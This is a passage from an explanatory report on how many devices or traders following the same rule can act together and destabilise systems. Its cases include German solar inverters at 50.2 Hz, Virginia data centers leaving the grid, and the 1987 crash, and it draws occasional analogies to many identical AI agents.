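The simulations covered one day with a new price every five minutes. In a market where only about 7.5% of the usual demand ignored the price, volatility was 51 times as high as with no consumers responding. In another, where 70% ignored it, volatility was 2.3 times as high. The two markets also had different cost curves, but volatility still grew as more demand responded in further runs with the same cost curve. By this account, having a small share of consumers on real-time prices is fairly harmless, but it becomes dangerous when a large share of demand reacts strongly.

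Basing the operator's forecast on several past periods instead of one helped only a little. The simulated market then settled from any starting point only if θ* was below about 1.05. This model and Hirth's are compatible because they assume different things about what the price-setter knows. Retailers who can predict the fleet's response produce a balanced price, but an operator who learns of it only afterwards may not.

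Consumers who can postpone their electricity use can also make prices unstable. *Stability Analysis of Wholesale Electricity Markets under Dynamic Consumption Models* (Zhou, Roozbehani and colleagues, 2016) models consumers who compare the current price with the previous one and decide how much use to postpone, given the inconvenience. It assumes that the cost of producing one more unit and the inconvenience of postponing one more both grow in proportion to the amount. Under these assumptions, the market was stable only if the production cost of one more unit grew less than half as fast as the inconvenience of postponing one more. At a ratio of 0.48, prices settled, and at 0.51 they swung ever more widely. Car charging may be on the unstable side, because a sleeping driver isn't inconvenienced if the car charges at 3 a.m. instead of 2 a.m.

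This kind of electricity price feedback counteracts the original price movement and causes trouble by overshooting. In financial markets, feedback can instead push prices further in the same direction.

### Devices that bid for power

Appliances that bid for power in a local market can also synchronize. *Load Synchronization and Sustained Oscillations Induced by Transactive Control* shows how this happens in a simulation of 1,000 air conditioners. The market set a new price every five minutes. Each unit bid more when its room was warmer and could run only if its bid at least matched the price.

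For the first six hours the starting price was $42 per MWh, and most units bid too little to run. Their rooms warmed until they were all about equally far above the desired temperature. The price then dropped to $20, and so many units bid enough to run that they reached the limit of the local line, which held total demand flat. When the price fell again, to $9, demand began to swing widely. Units with similar bids switched on together, cooled their rooms, lowered their bids and switched off, while the rooms of another group warmed and those units switched on instead.

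Giving the units different target temperatures did not prevent the swings. The swings depended on how far each room was from its own target, and the long period of high prices had made those distances similar. Devices with different settings can therefore still become synchronized if they have recently responded to the same prices.

### Water heaters in an Atlanta neighborhood

Field measurements of device synchronization are rare, and some of the most detailed come from a neighborhood of 46 townhomes in Atlanta. All the homes have the same model of water heater, and a neighborhood controller schedules each heater to minimize its electricity cost while keeping the water warm enough. Every heater gets the same price signal from the utility. The utility sets this signal according to when it wants demand to fall, so the signal is fixed within a day.

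*Using Synchronization as an Indicator of Controllability* (Tsybina, Lebakula and colleagues, 2023) compared two weeks of this control in the autumn of 2022 with two earlier weeks in which the controller was idle. The evening peak moved later. After allowing for a general rise in load between the two periods, the heaters' combined demand fell by 0.4 kW between 6 and 7 p.m. and by 0.8 kW between 7 and 8 p.m. That is less than 20 watts per home, so the utility gained little in the hours it cared about most.

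The researchers measured synchronization by comparing which heaters were on or off at the same times. Over about two months of control, the heaters behaved more alike in hours when their load was higher, with a correlation of about 0.47. But in the idle weeks they also behaved alike around the morning and evening peaks, when people shower and wash up. Some of the synchronization therefore probably came from household routines, and the correlation alone cannot show how much came from the price.

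In the morning, the signal encouraged heaters to use less power at 7 a.m. and catch up an hour later, but no such pattern appeared. Load and synchronization moved together only at 9 and 10 a.m., and Tsybina and colleagues had no consistent explanation for these results.

*The Empirical Effect of Fleet Optimization on Synchronization and Rebound Effects* (2023) examined 42 water heaters in Atlanta and found that their loads became more alike under control than in an idle period, which also supports a real effect of the controller. But identical heaters with the same controller and the same price did not all rebound equally. According to *Structural differences between morning and evening peak optimized water heaters*, part of the fleet had a clear rebound while another part had little or none, depending on how much hot water the household used.

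## German solar inverters set to switch off at the same frequency

Around 2011, several hundred thousand solar systems in Germany had the same safety setting, which would switch them off as soon as the grid frequency reached 50.2 Hz. On a sunny day, that could have removed more generation than the European grid held in reserve. The systems would have switched off within a fraction of a second, whereas price-following car chargers create a peak over an hour or more. No such loss of generation occurred. Engineers found the danger by analysis, and Germany then spent years changing the settings of equipment already in use.

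### A signal that every inverter measures

A surplus of generation raises the grid frequency, just as a television pickup lowers it. Continental Europe's grid also runs at 50 Hz, and its frequency is the same from Portugal to Poland and from Denmark to Turkey, apart from differences that last a few seconds or less, according to *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2013), a simulation study by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators. A solar system's inverter, which turns the panels' direct current into alternating current, measures this frequency at its own connection, so every inverter receives the same signal without anyone sending a message.

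Under requirements introduced in 2005 and 2006, generators on the low-voltage network had to switch off immediately at 50.2 Hz, as Michael Döring of the consultancy Ecofys explains in an article. Such limits were meant partly to protect people. If a fault cuts a street off from the main grid, its solar panels may keep the wires live. The frequency in the isolated area is likely to drift, so a narrow limit helps detect the separation. Large power stations, by contrast, had to stay connected between 47.5 and 51.5 Hz.

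The low-voltage rule had little effect on the grid as a whole while solar power was negligible. But by mid-2012, Germany had about 31 GW of solar capacity, roughly 70% of it connected to the low-voltage network.

### From a surplus to a shortage

A frequency of 50.2 Hz indicates too much generation, so switching some off is the right response, but switching off too much creates a shortage. Suppose the grid has a surplus of 2 GW. If 0.1 GW of solar power switches off, the surplus shrinks slightly, and if 2 GW switches off, supply and demand balance. If 9 GW switches off, the surplus becomes a shortage of 7 GW.

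The *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011) identified about 315,000 systems for retrofitting, with a total capacity of 9 GW. *Grid-related ancillary services*, from the German economics ministry (BMWi), compares this with a European balancing reserve of up to 3 GW. Döring puts the worst case higher, at about 14 GW. The 9 GW figure excludes systems of 10 kW or less, such as those on single-family homes, which probably explains part of the difference.

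ENTSO-E simulated a sudden loss of 2 GW of demand, as when a cable exporting power to Britain fails, at a time of low demand and high solar and wind output. The grid frequency was 50.1 Hz at the start of the simulation.

| Frequency reached | What switches off | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 50.2 Hz | Mostly solar systems | 6.5 GW |
| 49.8 Hz | Further small generators | 0.1 GW |
| 49.7 Hz | Mostly solar systems | 1.7 GW |
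| 49.5 Hz | Mostly wind and other small plants | 10.4 GW |
| 49.0 Hz | Customers, by automatic load shedding | as needed |

Each loss of generation pushes the frequency down to the next threshold. The simulation assumes that Germany and Italy had finished the retrofits then under way. ENTSO-E expected that without those retrofits, the first round of load shedding would not stop the fall in frequency.

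ENTSO-E concluded that, to avoid the cascade, no more than 6 GW of capacity in all of continental Europe should switch off at 50.2 Hz, but Germany alone had 14 GW. The 6 GW would produce about 4.5 GW on a sunny day, and in the simulation its loss left the frequency just above 49.7 Hz.

It was less certain that the grid would ever reach 50.2 Hz in sunshine. The German electrical engineering association VDE and its partners said in *Nachrüstung von Solarstromanlagen zur Lösung der 50,2-Hz-Problematik geplant* (2011) that this frequency had never occurred in normal operation and was unlikely to. But according to Döring, the frequency in Germany did reach 50.2 Hz during two major disturbances, the Italian blackout of 2003 and the European grid failure of 2006, when the country had much less solar power to lose.

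Smaller events could also combine to push the grid to the shutoff threshold. In ENTSO-E's simulations, losing 2 GW of demand carried practically no risk of reaching the threshold if the grid started at exactly 50 Hz, but the risk was real, even at typical demand, if it started at 50.1 Hz. Measurements showed that the grid had been at about 50.1 Hz around midday on 4 May 2012.

Each inverter did what the rule required, so testing a single one could not have revealed the problem. *The German 50.2 Hz problem*, from DNV, a company that tests and certifies energy equipment, argues that only tests of the whole system would have revealed it.

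### Making the fleet respond gradually

The 2011 study set out three ways to change the inverters.

| Change | As frequency rises | Reconnection |
|---|---|---|
| Update to the new low-voltage standard | Output falls gradually | At 50.05 Hz, after 60 seconds |
| Update to the medium-voltage guideline | Output falls gradually | At 50.05 Hz |
| New cut-off frequencies | Inverters switch off at different points | After 30 seconds |

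With a gradual response, an inverter starts to reduce its output at 50.2 Hz and disconnects only above 51.5 Hz. *Einordnung des Verhaltens dezentraler Erzeugungsanlagen bei Frequenzabweichungen* (Döring, Beier and colleagues, 2018) models a reduction of 4% for each additional 0.1 Hz. At 50.3 Hz, a 9 GW fleet would then lose 0.36 GW instead of all 9 GW. The inverters' actions would still be perfectly correlated, because they would still be copies running one policy on one signal. That correlation does little harm when each copy's response is small and grows with the size of the problem.

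Many older inverters could only be fully on or off. The study expected about two-thirds of the retrofit to rely on giving these inverters different cut-off frequencies, so that the fleet would switch off in steps. This method, called parameter dispersion, is also a possible remedy for AI agents acting alike.

VDE expected the scattered cut-offs to produce practically the same total behavior as the gradual reduction. The values that Germany later adopted make the response considerably steeper. Inverters with coarse settings received one of eight frequencies from 50.3 to 51.0 Hz, so a 9 GW fleet of only these inverters would lose about 1.1 GW at each step, still well within the 3 GW reserve. Döring and colleagues also noted that nobody had specified how quickly these inverters should switch off once they reached their thresholds.

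If all the inverters reconnect as soon as the frequency recovers, they can push it over the limit and switch off again, which DNV calls the "yo-yo effect". A fixed waiting time prevents rapid switching but does not by itself stop the inverters from reconnecting together. ENTSO-E therefore recommended that a generator wait until the frequency had been between 49.9 and 50.1 Hz for one to five minutes, and then raise its output by no more than 20% of its maximum per minute.

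### The retrofit

New solar systems could follow revised settings from April 2011 and had to from January 2012. Changing existing systems was harder. Germany made those changes compulsory in July 2012 through the System Stability Ordinance, published as the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes* (2012).

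For the low-voltage network, the ordinance mainly covered systems above 10 kW that started operating between September 2005 and the end of 2011. Existing inverters that could reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose had to be set to do so, and the rest had to be set to switch off at different frequencies. No change was required if even that would have meant replacing the inverter. The largest systems had to be adjusted by August 2013 and the smallest by the end of 2014.

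The ordinance required an even spread of cut-off frequencies across the affected capacity in each transmission operator's area. The transmission operators, not the owners, had to supply the value for each inverter. If installers had chosen freely, many might have used the same default and created a new common threshold.

The work was mostly a software update or a change of settings, but an electrician usually had to visit, because remote access was often possible only for systems much larger than 100 kW. The 2011 study estimated the cost at €65 million to €175 million, or about €200 to €560 per system. Electricity customers paid half the cost through network charges and half through the surcharge that funded renewable energy, according to the legal database Ecolex. Owners who did not cooperate risked losing their guaranteed payments for solar power.

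In August 2014, pv magazine reported that only about half of some 400,000 systems were finished. It attributed delays to the number of parties involved, including network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers. The program was complete by the end of 2018, and Döring and colleagues put its final size at about 500,000 systems totaling 14.5 GW. They estimated that between 2.65 and 3.35 GW in Germany could still switch off at the old threshold, close to the country's limit of 3.16 GW.

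Only Germany and Italy had carried out full programs by then. Network operators in France, Belgium and the Czech Republic preferred to wait for old inverters to wear out. Across continental Europe, about 12 GW still had the 50.2 Hz setting.

Even so, Döring and colleagues judged the remaining risk from high frequency to be low. ENTSO-E's worst case had combined very low demand with very high solar output, which rarely coincide. They simulated every hour of a year and found that losing 2 GW of demand when the frequency was already 50.1 Hz would push it past 50.2 Hz in nearly 400 hours, all of them at night, when at most 0.65 GW would have switched off. The retrofit therefore seems to protect mainly against a larger disturbance on a sunny day.

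Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability even at peak* reports that the gradual response has been mandatory for solar inverters across Europe since 2018. It also reports that the response has helped stabilize the frequency in real incidents, but gives no details of them.

### The 49.5 Hz problem

The 2011 study also noted that many wind farms, biomass plants, small hydroelectric plants and combined heat and power plants would switch off if the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz. A later study for the economics ministry found that this affected 27 GW of capacity, and about 21,000 plants needed new settings.

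Switching off at 49.5 Hz is harmful at any scale, because the grid is already short of power and every plant that disconnects makes the shortage worse. At 50.2 Hz the grid has a surplus, so the first inverters to switch off help, and the danger comes from too many doing so.

The German cabinet adopted an amendment to the ordinance in December 2014. The amendment required the plants to stay connected from 47.5 to 50.2 Hz and spread their upper cut-off frequencies evenly between 50.2 and 51.5 Hz. By the end of 2018, Döring and colleagues estimated that at most 1.2 GW in Germany could still disconnect at low frequency, slightly below the country's limit.

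The rest of Europe remained at risk. In the same hour-by-hour simulation, losing 3 GW of generation with the frequency starting at 49.9 Hz led to load shedding in 341 hours of the year. Retrofitting 3 GW more than already planned, chosen from plants with cut-offs above 49.5 Hz, would have prevented this in every hour. Most of the larger group of plants set to 49.5 Hz could have kept their settings, because the frequency would no longer have fallen that far. An extra 1 GW of fast reserve would have had the same effect without changing any plants.

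### Inverters that misread the frequency in California

The German cascade happened only in simulations, but California lost a smaller amount of solar power on 16 August 2016. The Blue Cut wildfire caused a short circuit on a 500 kV transmission line, and protective equipment cleared the fault in about 42 milliseconds without cutting off any solar plant. Solar generation still fell by 1,178 MW. The *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017), from NERC, the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, traced the loss to the inverters' own responses.

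About 700 MW switched off because inverters measured a frequency below 57 Hz. The true frequency, normally 60 Hz in North America, never fell below 59.867 Hz. The fault had distorted the voltage wave and shifted it abruptly in time. An inverter that calculates frequency from a very short stretch of such a wave can be badly wrong, and these inverters were set to switch off within 10 milliseconds. When manufacturers replayed the recorded wave into their inverters, one model reproduced the error.

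These inverters shared a measurement error as well as a cut-off threshold. Different cut-off frequencies might have kept some of them running, but their readings would still have been wrong, by an amount that depended on the fault. The manufacturer and the Californian grid operator instead agreed that inverters should wait five seconds before acting on low frequency, which is long enough for the distortion to pass.

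The short reaction time came partly from many manufacturers misunderstanding NERC's standard, which listed "instantaneous trip" at 57 Hz and below. The standard allowed generators to switch off at those frequencies if they needed to protect themselves, but the manufacturers thought it required generators to switch off.

Another 450 MW or so stopped even though the inverters' measurements were correct. Most inverters on the transmission network paused whenever the voltage fell below 90% or rose above 110% of normal, and after this fault they took about two minutes to return to full output. More than one product used this setting. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018) lists 26 solar developments and 10 inverter manufacturers in its data on the event. One manufacturer said that 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement to keep supplying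 current at low voltage.

Once engineers knew what to look for, they found 11 such losses between August 2016 and May 2017, ranging from 30 MW to the original 1,178 MW. The problem continued after the first round of fixes. NERC's *2023 Southwest UT Disturbance Report* (2023) describes another widespread loss of solar generation in Utah in April 2023. Large electricity users can also disconnect together, as data centers in Virginia did.

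## Virginia data centers that left the grid together

Northern Virginia has so many data centers that one power line fault can remove more than 1,000 MW of electricity demand from the grid. This happened in July 2024, February 2025 and July 2026. Each time, the data centers switched to their own backup power at almost the same time, although the grid could still supply them. Grid operators measured all three losses as they occurred.

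*Ride-through* means staying connected to the grid during a brief disturbance. The data centers failed to ride through because their protective equipment disconnected them. Some of the computers may have been running AI models, but the models played no part in the disconnections.

### Six faults in 82 seconds

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects a line from voltage surges, failed on a 230 kV transmission line. The failure caused a short circuit that lowered the voltage in the surrounding area until circuit breakers disconnected the line 42 milliseconds later, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (January 2025).

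Many short circuits on overhead lines, such as those caused by lightning, are temporary, so breakers automatically reconnect the line after a pause. This is called reclosing. But the failed arrester was a permanent fault, so each reclosing caused another short circuit and voltage dip. Both ends of the line reclosed together once, and then each end reclosed separately twice more. Including the dip from the original fault, there were six dips in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, and the voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. The breakers worked correctly every time and finally left the line disconnected.

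About 1,500 MW of demand disappeared, all of it from data centers. The utility's equipment had not disconnected any of the data centers. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counts about 60 load points, supplied by 25 to 30 substations. Each load point lost 2 to 85 MW. The average loss was about 25 MW, which would have little effect on a large grid if only one point disconnected.

The lost demand left a surplus of generation, which raised the grid frequency to 60.047 Hz, and it took about four minutes to settle. Voltage also rose to 7% above normal because less power was flowing through the lines. Operators lowered it by disconnecting capacitor banks, which support the voltage when lines are heavily loaded. Neither rise was dangerous, but NERC noted that engineers had historically planned the grid for sudden losses of generation, not for losses of demand on this scale.

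### Why most of the load left on the third dip

A data center protects its computers with an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which takes over as soon as the grid voltage drops. In the most common designs, the UPS runs on batteries during the dip and returns the load to the grid once the voltage recovers, so demand on the grid falls only briefly. In 2024, however, about 1,260 MW of data center load disconnected on the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours.

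NERC learned the explanation from the data centers' owners. Some sites had control logic that counted voltage dips and, typically after three within one minute, switched the site to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. Such a rule may exist because repeated dips can be the start of a longer outage, and a site's batteries last only long enough to start its generators.

The third dip came 15.9 seconds after the first, so sites using the typical rule all reached their limit at the same moment. If the third dip had come just over a minute after the first, and the later reclosing attempts had kept their spacing, no one-minute period would have contained three dips, and the same permanent fault and six dips would not have triggered the rule. NERC therefore recommended that utilities consider voltage-sensitive loads when they configure reclosing.

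### More events, and a second wave

On February 17, 2025, another transmission fault in Virginia led to a similar loss. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states, puts the loss at about 1,500 MW. Utility Dive reports NERC's figure of 1,800 MW and a separate loss of 428 MW in the same month. The presentation *Practical Guidance and Considerations for Large Load Interconnections* attributes the 2024 and 2025 losses to uncoordinated protection inside dozens of data centers.

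CIGRE USNC (2025), the American branch of an international association of power engineers, lists three smaller losses in Ireland, the largest of them 321 MW. It also lists a loss of about 1,500 MW in Texas, where cryptocurrency miners had disconnected repeatedly.

The largest load loss in PJM's history came on July 22, 2026. At 7:56 a.m., a conductor pulled out of its connecting sleeve on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia. Wharton's *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026) presents preliminary findings from PJM and Dominion, the local utility. The line's reclosing sequence was almost identical to the one in 2024.

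| | July 10, 2024 | July 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First fault | 0 s | 0 s |
| Immediate reclosing | 0.5 s | about 1 s or less |
| One end recloses | 16 s | 16 s |
| Other end recloses | 21 s | 21 s |
| First end tries again | 76 s | 76 s |
| Other end tries again | 82 s | 81 s |
| Main loss of load | 1,260 MW at 16 s | 2,970 MW at 24 s |
| Second wave | none reported | 1,099 MW at 91 s |

A site that counted dips would have reached three at the same point in both events. But Wharton attributes the 2026 transfer only to the sites' ride-through performance and does not name the counting rule as a cause.

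Demand across PJM fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW in about a minute, a drop of 3.8%, and the frequency rose to 60.092 Hz. Operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance between supply and demand back within its permitted limit in nine minutes, while the standard allows 30. The data centers took longer to return, but their owners had moved the load back to the grid within 30 minutes.

According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, the voltage rose when 2,970 MW of demand left the grid, and the high voltage caused a second group of data centers, with 1,099 MW of demand, to disconnect.

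This explanation is plausible, but the published times neither confirm it nor rule it out. Dominion's timeline puts the second wave ten seconds after the line's last reclosing attempt, so new dips may have contributed. But PJM's measurements show that almost all of the fall in demand had happened by 7:56:45, nearly a minute before Dominion's time for the second wave. The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, about 300 MW more than the fall PJM recorded. Some sites may have returned between the waves, or the two companies' measurements may not match.

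### Reacting to the fault and reacting to each other

In the first wave, the data centers reacted to the same fault, and they would have disconnected together even if none of them had affected the grid. An engineer who knew every site's settings could have estimated the loss in advance by adding up the load of the sites that a given voltage dip would disconnect.

According to PJM, the second wave of sites reacted to what the first group had done. The original voltage dip was a fixed signal, since nothing the data centers did could change it. The voltage afterwards was a responsive signal. Each departure raised it, which made further departures more likely. With car chargers, price feedback usually makes further responses less likely.

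The strength of this kind of feedback is the *loop gain*, the share of a movement that comes back as further movement in the same direction after everyone reacts to it. If the first wave caused the whole second wave, the loop gain was 1,099/2,970, or about 0.37. With the same gain in every later round, the total loss would have been

total loss = first wave ÷ (1 − loop gain) = 2,970 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 4,700 MW

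With a gain of 0.8, the total would have been nearly 15,000 MW. With a gain of 1 or more, sites would have kept leaving until every site sensitive to high voltage was gone. In practice, the gain changes from round to round, because the most sensitive sites leave first and the grid's protection systems act. In 2026, some capacitor banks disconnected automatically, and operators also acted to lower the voltage.

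Feedback also makes testing harder. A data center could ride through a test that reproduced the original voltage dip and still disconnect when the voltage rose because its neighbors had disconnected. To identify such a site, engineers would also have to test it at the higher voltage, which they could estimate only if they knew how much other load would disconnect.

### How alike the data centers were

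Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026) that no individual setting was wrong. Moving to battery power costs a data center almost nothing, while losing power to its servers can be very expensive, so a cautious setting is sensible for each building. Such settings did no harm to the grid while the industry was small. Companies then copied reference designs from one campus to the next, which Savalia says caused data centers to disconnect from the grid together.

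Industry guidelines may have added to the similarity. According to Bauer, a trade group called the Data Center Coalition told NERC that its members' designs follow the ITIC curve, a common guideline for how much voltage disturbance computer equipment should tolerate.

The sites were far from identical, however. NERC found three main patterns of response in 2024, with many variations.

| Equipment or control | Response to a brief dip |
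|---|---|
| Battery UPS | Leaves the grid and returns quickly |
| Diesel rotary UPS, with a flywheel and an engine | Leaves at once and usually needs someone to reconnect it |
| Dip counter | Leaves for good after several dips, until someone reconnects it |

About 240 MW of the load lost in 2024 did not disconnect with the main group on the third dip. The load that disconnected in 2026 equaled about 60% of the combined maximum demand of northern Virginia's two main data center clusters. The clusters were probably running below their maximum that morning, so the share of their actual load that disconnected may have been higher, but a substantial part may well have stayed connected.

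This variety gave only limited protection. Owners could add a dip counter to both large central battery systems and small ones in individual server racks, so sites with different hardware could still follow the same rule. Different voltage thresholds would not have helped much either. Savalia says that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, tells planners to assume that a data center with unknown settings will disconnect if voltage stays below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds. The 2024 dips were so deep and long that sites set to 60%, 70% or 80% with a similar delay would all have reacted. Variety reduces a joint response only if the settings that trigger it differ enough for a disturbance to disconnect some sites and not others.

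Engineers also disagree about the cause. After the 2026 event, Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centers were "too sensitive" and were disconnecting too early. Savalia argues that the 2024 loss happened because nobody had coordinated two protection schemes, the line's reclosing and the data centers' counting of dips. Bernabeu's explanation implies that sites need to tolerate deeper or longer dips. Savalia's would also require them to count dips in a way that doesn't conflict with normal reclosing, and utilities would need to tell them how their lines reclose.

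### New rules for data centers

NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), an alert issued on May 4, listed seven actions for grid companies, including collecting the settings of data centers' backup systems, installing fault recorders, and preventing ordinary, correctly cleared faults from causing a loss of data center load. An earlier alert had shown that most companies lacked adequate procedures. Companies had to report their progress by August 3 but faced no penalty for failing to act.

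The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission in the United States, then ordered NERC to file mandatory standards. FERC issued the order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), on July 16, six days before the largest loss. NERC must file the first standards by December 31, 2026, and a plan for further standards by March 1, 2027.

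The first standards mainly require grid companies to set connection requirements and obtain the data needed to model data centers. They will not set minimum ride-through requirements, which Wharton expects in 2027. Walton (2026) reported in October, in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, that the proposed rules would apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more. NERC's draft criteria in May had started at 20 MW. The higher threshold could matter because many small losses can add up to a large one. In 2024 the average load point lost about 25 MW, although one site can have several load points.

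*NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM submitted proposals to FERC in November. PJM's proposal includes ride-through requirements. *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) reports that they would apply to sites of 50 MW or more from January 16, 2027, and that existing sites would have at least a year to comply. PJM already serves about 10 GW of such load and forecasts additions of up to 30 GW by 2030.

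Covering existing sites is important because they caused the losses, but Savalia warns that some installed equipment cannot ride through such faults and that some design changes would take years. Texas was more lenient. In July, its regulator approved ride-through rules (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*), but they exempt many sites that were already operating or had approval to connect by November 14, 2025.

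*PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026), a September presentation, describes a version of PJM's requirements that would let a data center draw less power from the grid during a deep voltage dip. The data center would have to return to more than 90% of its previous draw within two seconds of the voltage recovering. PJM says the rules it later filed would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centers had followed them.

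A rule that limits only the depth and length of a single dip still lets a site count dips and disconnect after several. Dominion addresses this by requiring large data centers to ride through at least six reclosing attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each, which closely matches the 2024 sequence. Egan and Choi also list a rule from American Electric Power, another utility in PJM's area, that requires data centers to ride through at least two consecutive voltage disturbances. A site could comply with that rule and still disconnect on the third disturbance.

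## Stock market crashes driven by similar trading rules

When data centers left the Virginia grid in 2026, the first departures may have caused further ones. Share prices can fall similarly if many investors follow rules to sell when prices drop, because each sale lowers the price and can trigger the next one. This happened in October 1987, when many funds followed much the same formula, and probably in August 2007, when funds had built similar portfolios. The flash crash of May 2010 involved different trading algorithms reacting to one another, so it is weaker evidence than the 1987 crash of how identical AI copies would behave. Investigators had detailed trading records for 1987 and 2010 but had to infer much of what happened in 2007.

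### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

Portfolio insurance was a method of limiting a fund's losses by selling as share prices fell and buying back as they rose. *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a recollection on stories.finance by someone who worked on the official inquiry, says it imitated a put option, which gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price. The imitation would cost less than a real option if prices were not too volatile.

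Suppose a fund is worth $100 million and its managers do not want it to fall below $80 million. Under a simple version of the formula, the fund keeps three times the $20 million difference, or $60 million, in shares and the rest in cash. If share prices fall by 10%, the fund loses $6 million and the difference shrinks to $14 million. The fund should now hold $42 million in shares but has $54 million, so it sells $12 million, a fifth of its original holding. The calculation does not depend on whether the shares have become cheap or how many other funds are selling.

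The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), known as the Brady Commission, found that a typical formula called for selling more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall. By October 1987, such formulas covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, more than four times the amount at the start of the year. Pension funds had also bought more shares as prices rose, because the formulas led managers to expect that they could sell quickly.

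On Wednesday, October 14, bad trade figures and a bill to end tax benefits for financing corporate takeovers pushed share prices down. By Friday evening the market had fallen about 10%. The formulas required sales of at least $12 billion by then (20% of $60 billion), but the funds had sold less than $4 billion. One adviser told a client over the weekend to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

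Most of these funds sold stock index futures, contracts whose value follows a basket of shares, because futures were quicker and cheaper to trade. Their selling pushed the price of futures below the value of the shares. Other traders then bought the cheap futures and sold the shares, which made prices fall on the stock exchange too.

On Monday, October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6%. Portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of shares, over 40% of futures volume excluding trades by the exchange's own floor traders. Three of them also sold almost $2 billion of shares directly. Even so, the insurers completed only a small fraction of the sales their formulas required.

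The insurers' unsold backlog lowered prices further, even before they sold it. Some hedge funds and other active traders understood the formulas, could see that the insurers were behind on their selling, and sold first in the hope of buying back at lower prices. AI agents with a predictable selling rule could attract the same kind of trading.

According to the Brady Commission, portfolio insurers had relied on an "illusion of liquidity". A single fund could sell quickly without moving the price much, so each fund's plan looked sound on its own. The plans failed when many funds sold at once, much as smart chargers' plans can fail when they all pick the same cheap hour.

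The trading records are strong evidence that the formulas amplified the crash, but it is less clear from them how much of the fall the formulas caused. Portfolio insurers made about 23% of the share sales, by value, among the large institutions the commission tracked on the New York Stock Exchange that Monday, and mutual funds made more. London's market was also down 10% by midday, before New York opened.

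The funds also differed from one another. Some could trade only futures while others could also sell shares, and at least one changed its method on Monday morning. They used the same formula and responded to the same signal, the market price, but people carried out many of the trades and fell behind. Software agents that place their own orders might not have that delay.

### How selling multiplies

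The formula used for the data centers' second wave also describes a falling market. Suppose news lowers share prices by d, and the selling this triggers lowers them by a further fraction k of that amount. The second fall, kd, triggers more selling and a third fall of k²d, and so on. The total is

S = d + kd + k²d + k³d + …

Multiplying by k gives the same series without its first term, so S − kS = d, and therefore

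S = d / (1 − k)

Here k is the loop gain. The table shows what happens after news that would lower prices by 2% on its own.

| Total fall | k = 0.5 | k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone reacts | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| After one round of selling | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| After two rounds | 3.5% | 4.9% |
| After five rounds | 3.9% | 7.4% |
| In the end | 4.0% | 10.0% |

With k = 0.5 the total fall is twice the initial one, and with k = 0.8 it is five times the initial one. A larger k also makes the fall last longer. After five rounds, prices have almost stopped falling with k = 0.5, but a quarter of the fall is still to come with k = 0.8. If k is 1 or more, the series has no finite total, and prices keep falling until the sellers run out of shares or something else changes.

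Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, a study of AI wealth advisers, defines the loop gain, k, as the share of the market that follows the selling rule, multiplied by how much the rule sells for a given fall and by how far those sales move the price. Doubling the money under the rule therefore doubles k, but can much more than double the damage. If k had been 0.2 at the beginning of 1987, a fourfold increase in insured assets would have raised it to 0.8, and the final fall from 1.25 times the initial one to 5 times. These values are illustrative, because the 1987 sales figures are not enough to determine k. They show how a rule that has seemed harmless for years can become dangerous as more money follows it, even if the rule itself does not change.

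The loop gain changes during a crash. Kohli assumes, in line with research on large trades, that each additional dollar of selling moves the price less than the one before. This makes k smaller as the imbalance grows, which tends to limit a cascade. But a given sale moves the price further when markets are volatile, which makes k larger. A value of k measured on a calm day could therefore be too low for a crash.

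Electricity prices usually have the opposite effect, because extra charging raises the price and discourages more charging, so k is negative. With k = −0.5, the formula gives a final movement two-thirds as large as the initial one. In stock markets, investors who buy when prices fall normally keep k low. Portfolio insurance led a large group of investors to sell at once when prices fell, and there were too few buyers to offset their sales.

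### Quantitative funds in August 2007

In August 2007, a group of market-neutral hedge funds run by computer models lost money at the same time, although they had not bought the same formula. A market-neutral fund buys shares its model rates as cheap and *shorts* an equal value of shares the model rates as expensive, meaning that it borrows and sells them, planning to buy them back later. If the whole market falls, its gains on the shorted shares roughly cancel its losses on the shares it bought.

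These funds lost heavily on Tuesday, August 7, and Wednesday, August 8, while the stock market moved relatively little. Most kept losing on Thursday. On Friday, the price movements behind the losses partly reversed. The financial press reported month-to-date losses of 5% to 30% at some funds that had been among the most consistently profitable in the industry.

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, proposed that one or more large funds had quickly closed their positions, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage-related investments. A fund that closes its positions sells the shares it owns and buys back the ones it has shorted. The selling lowers prices and the buying raises them, so every other fund with the same positions loses on both. Some of those funds then cut their positions to limit their risk, which moved prices further in the same direction.

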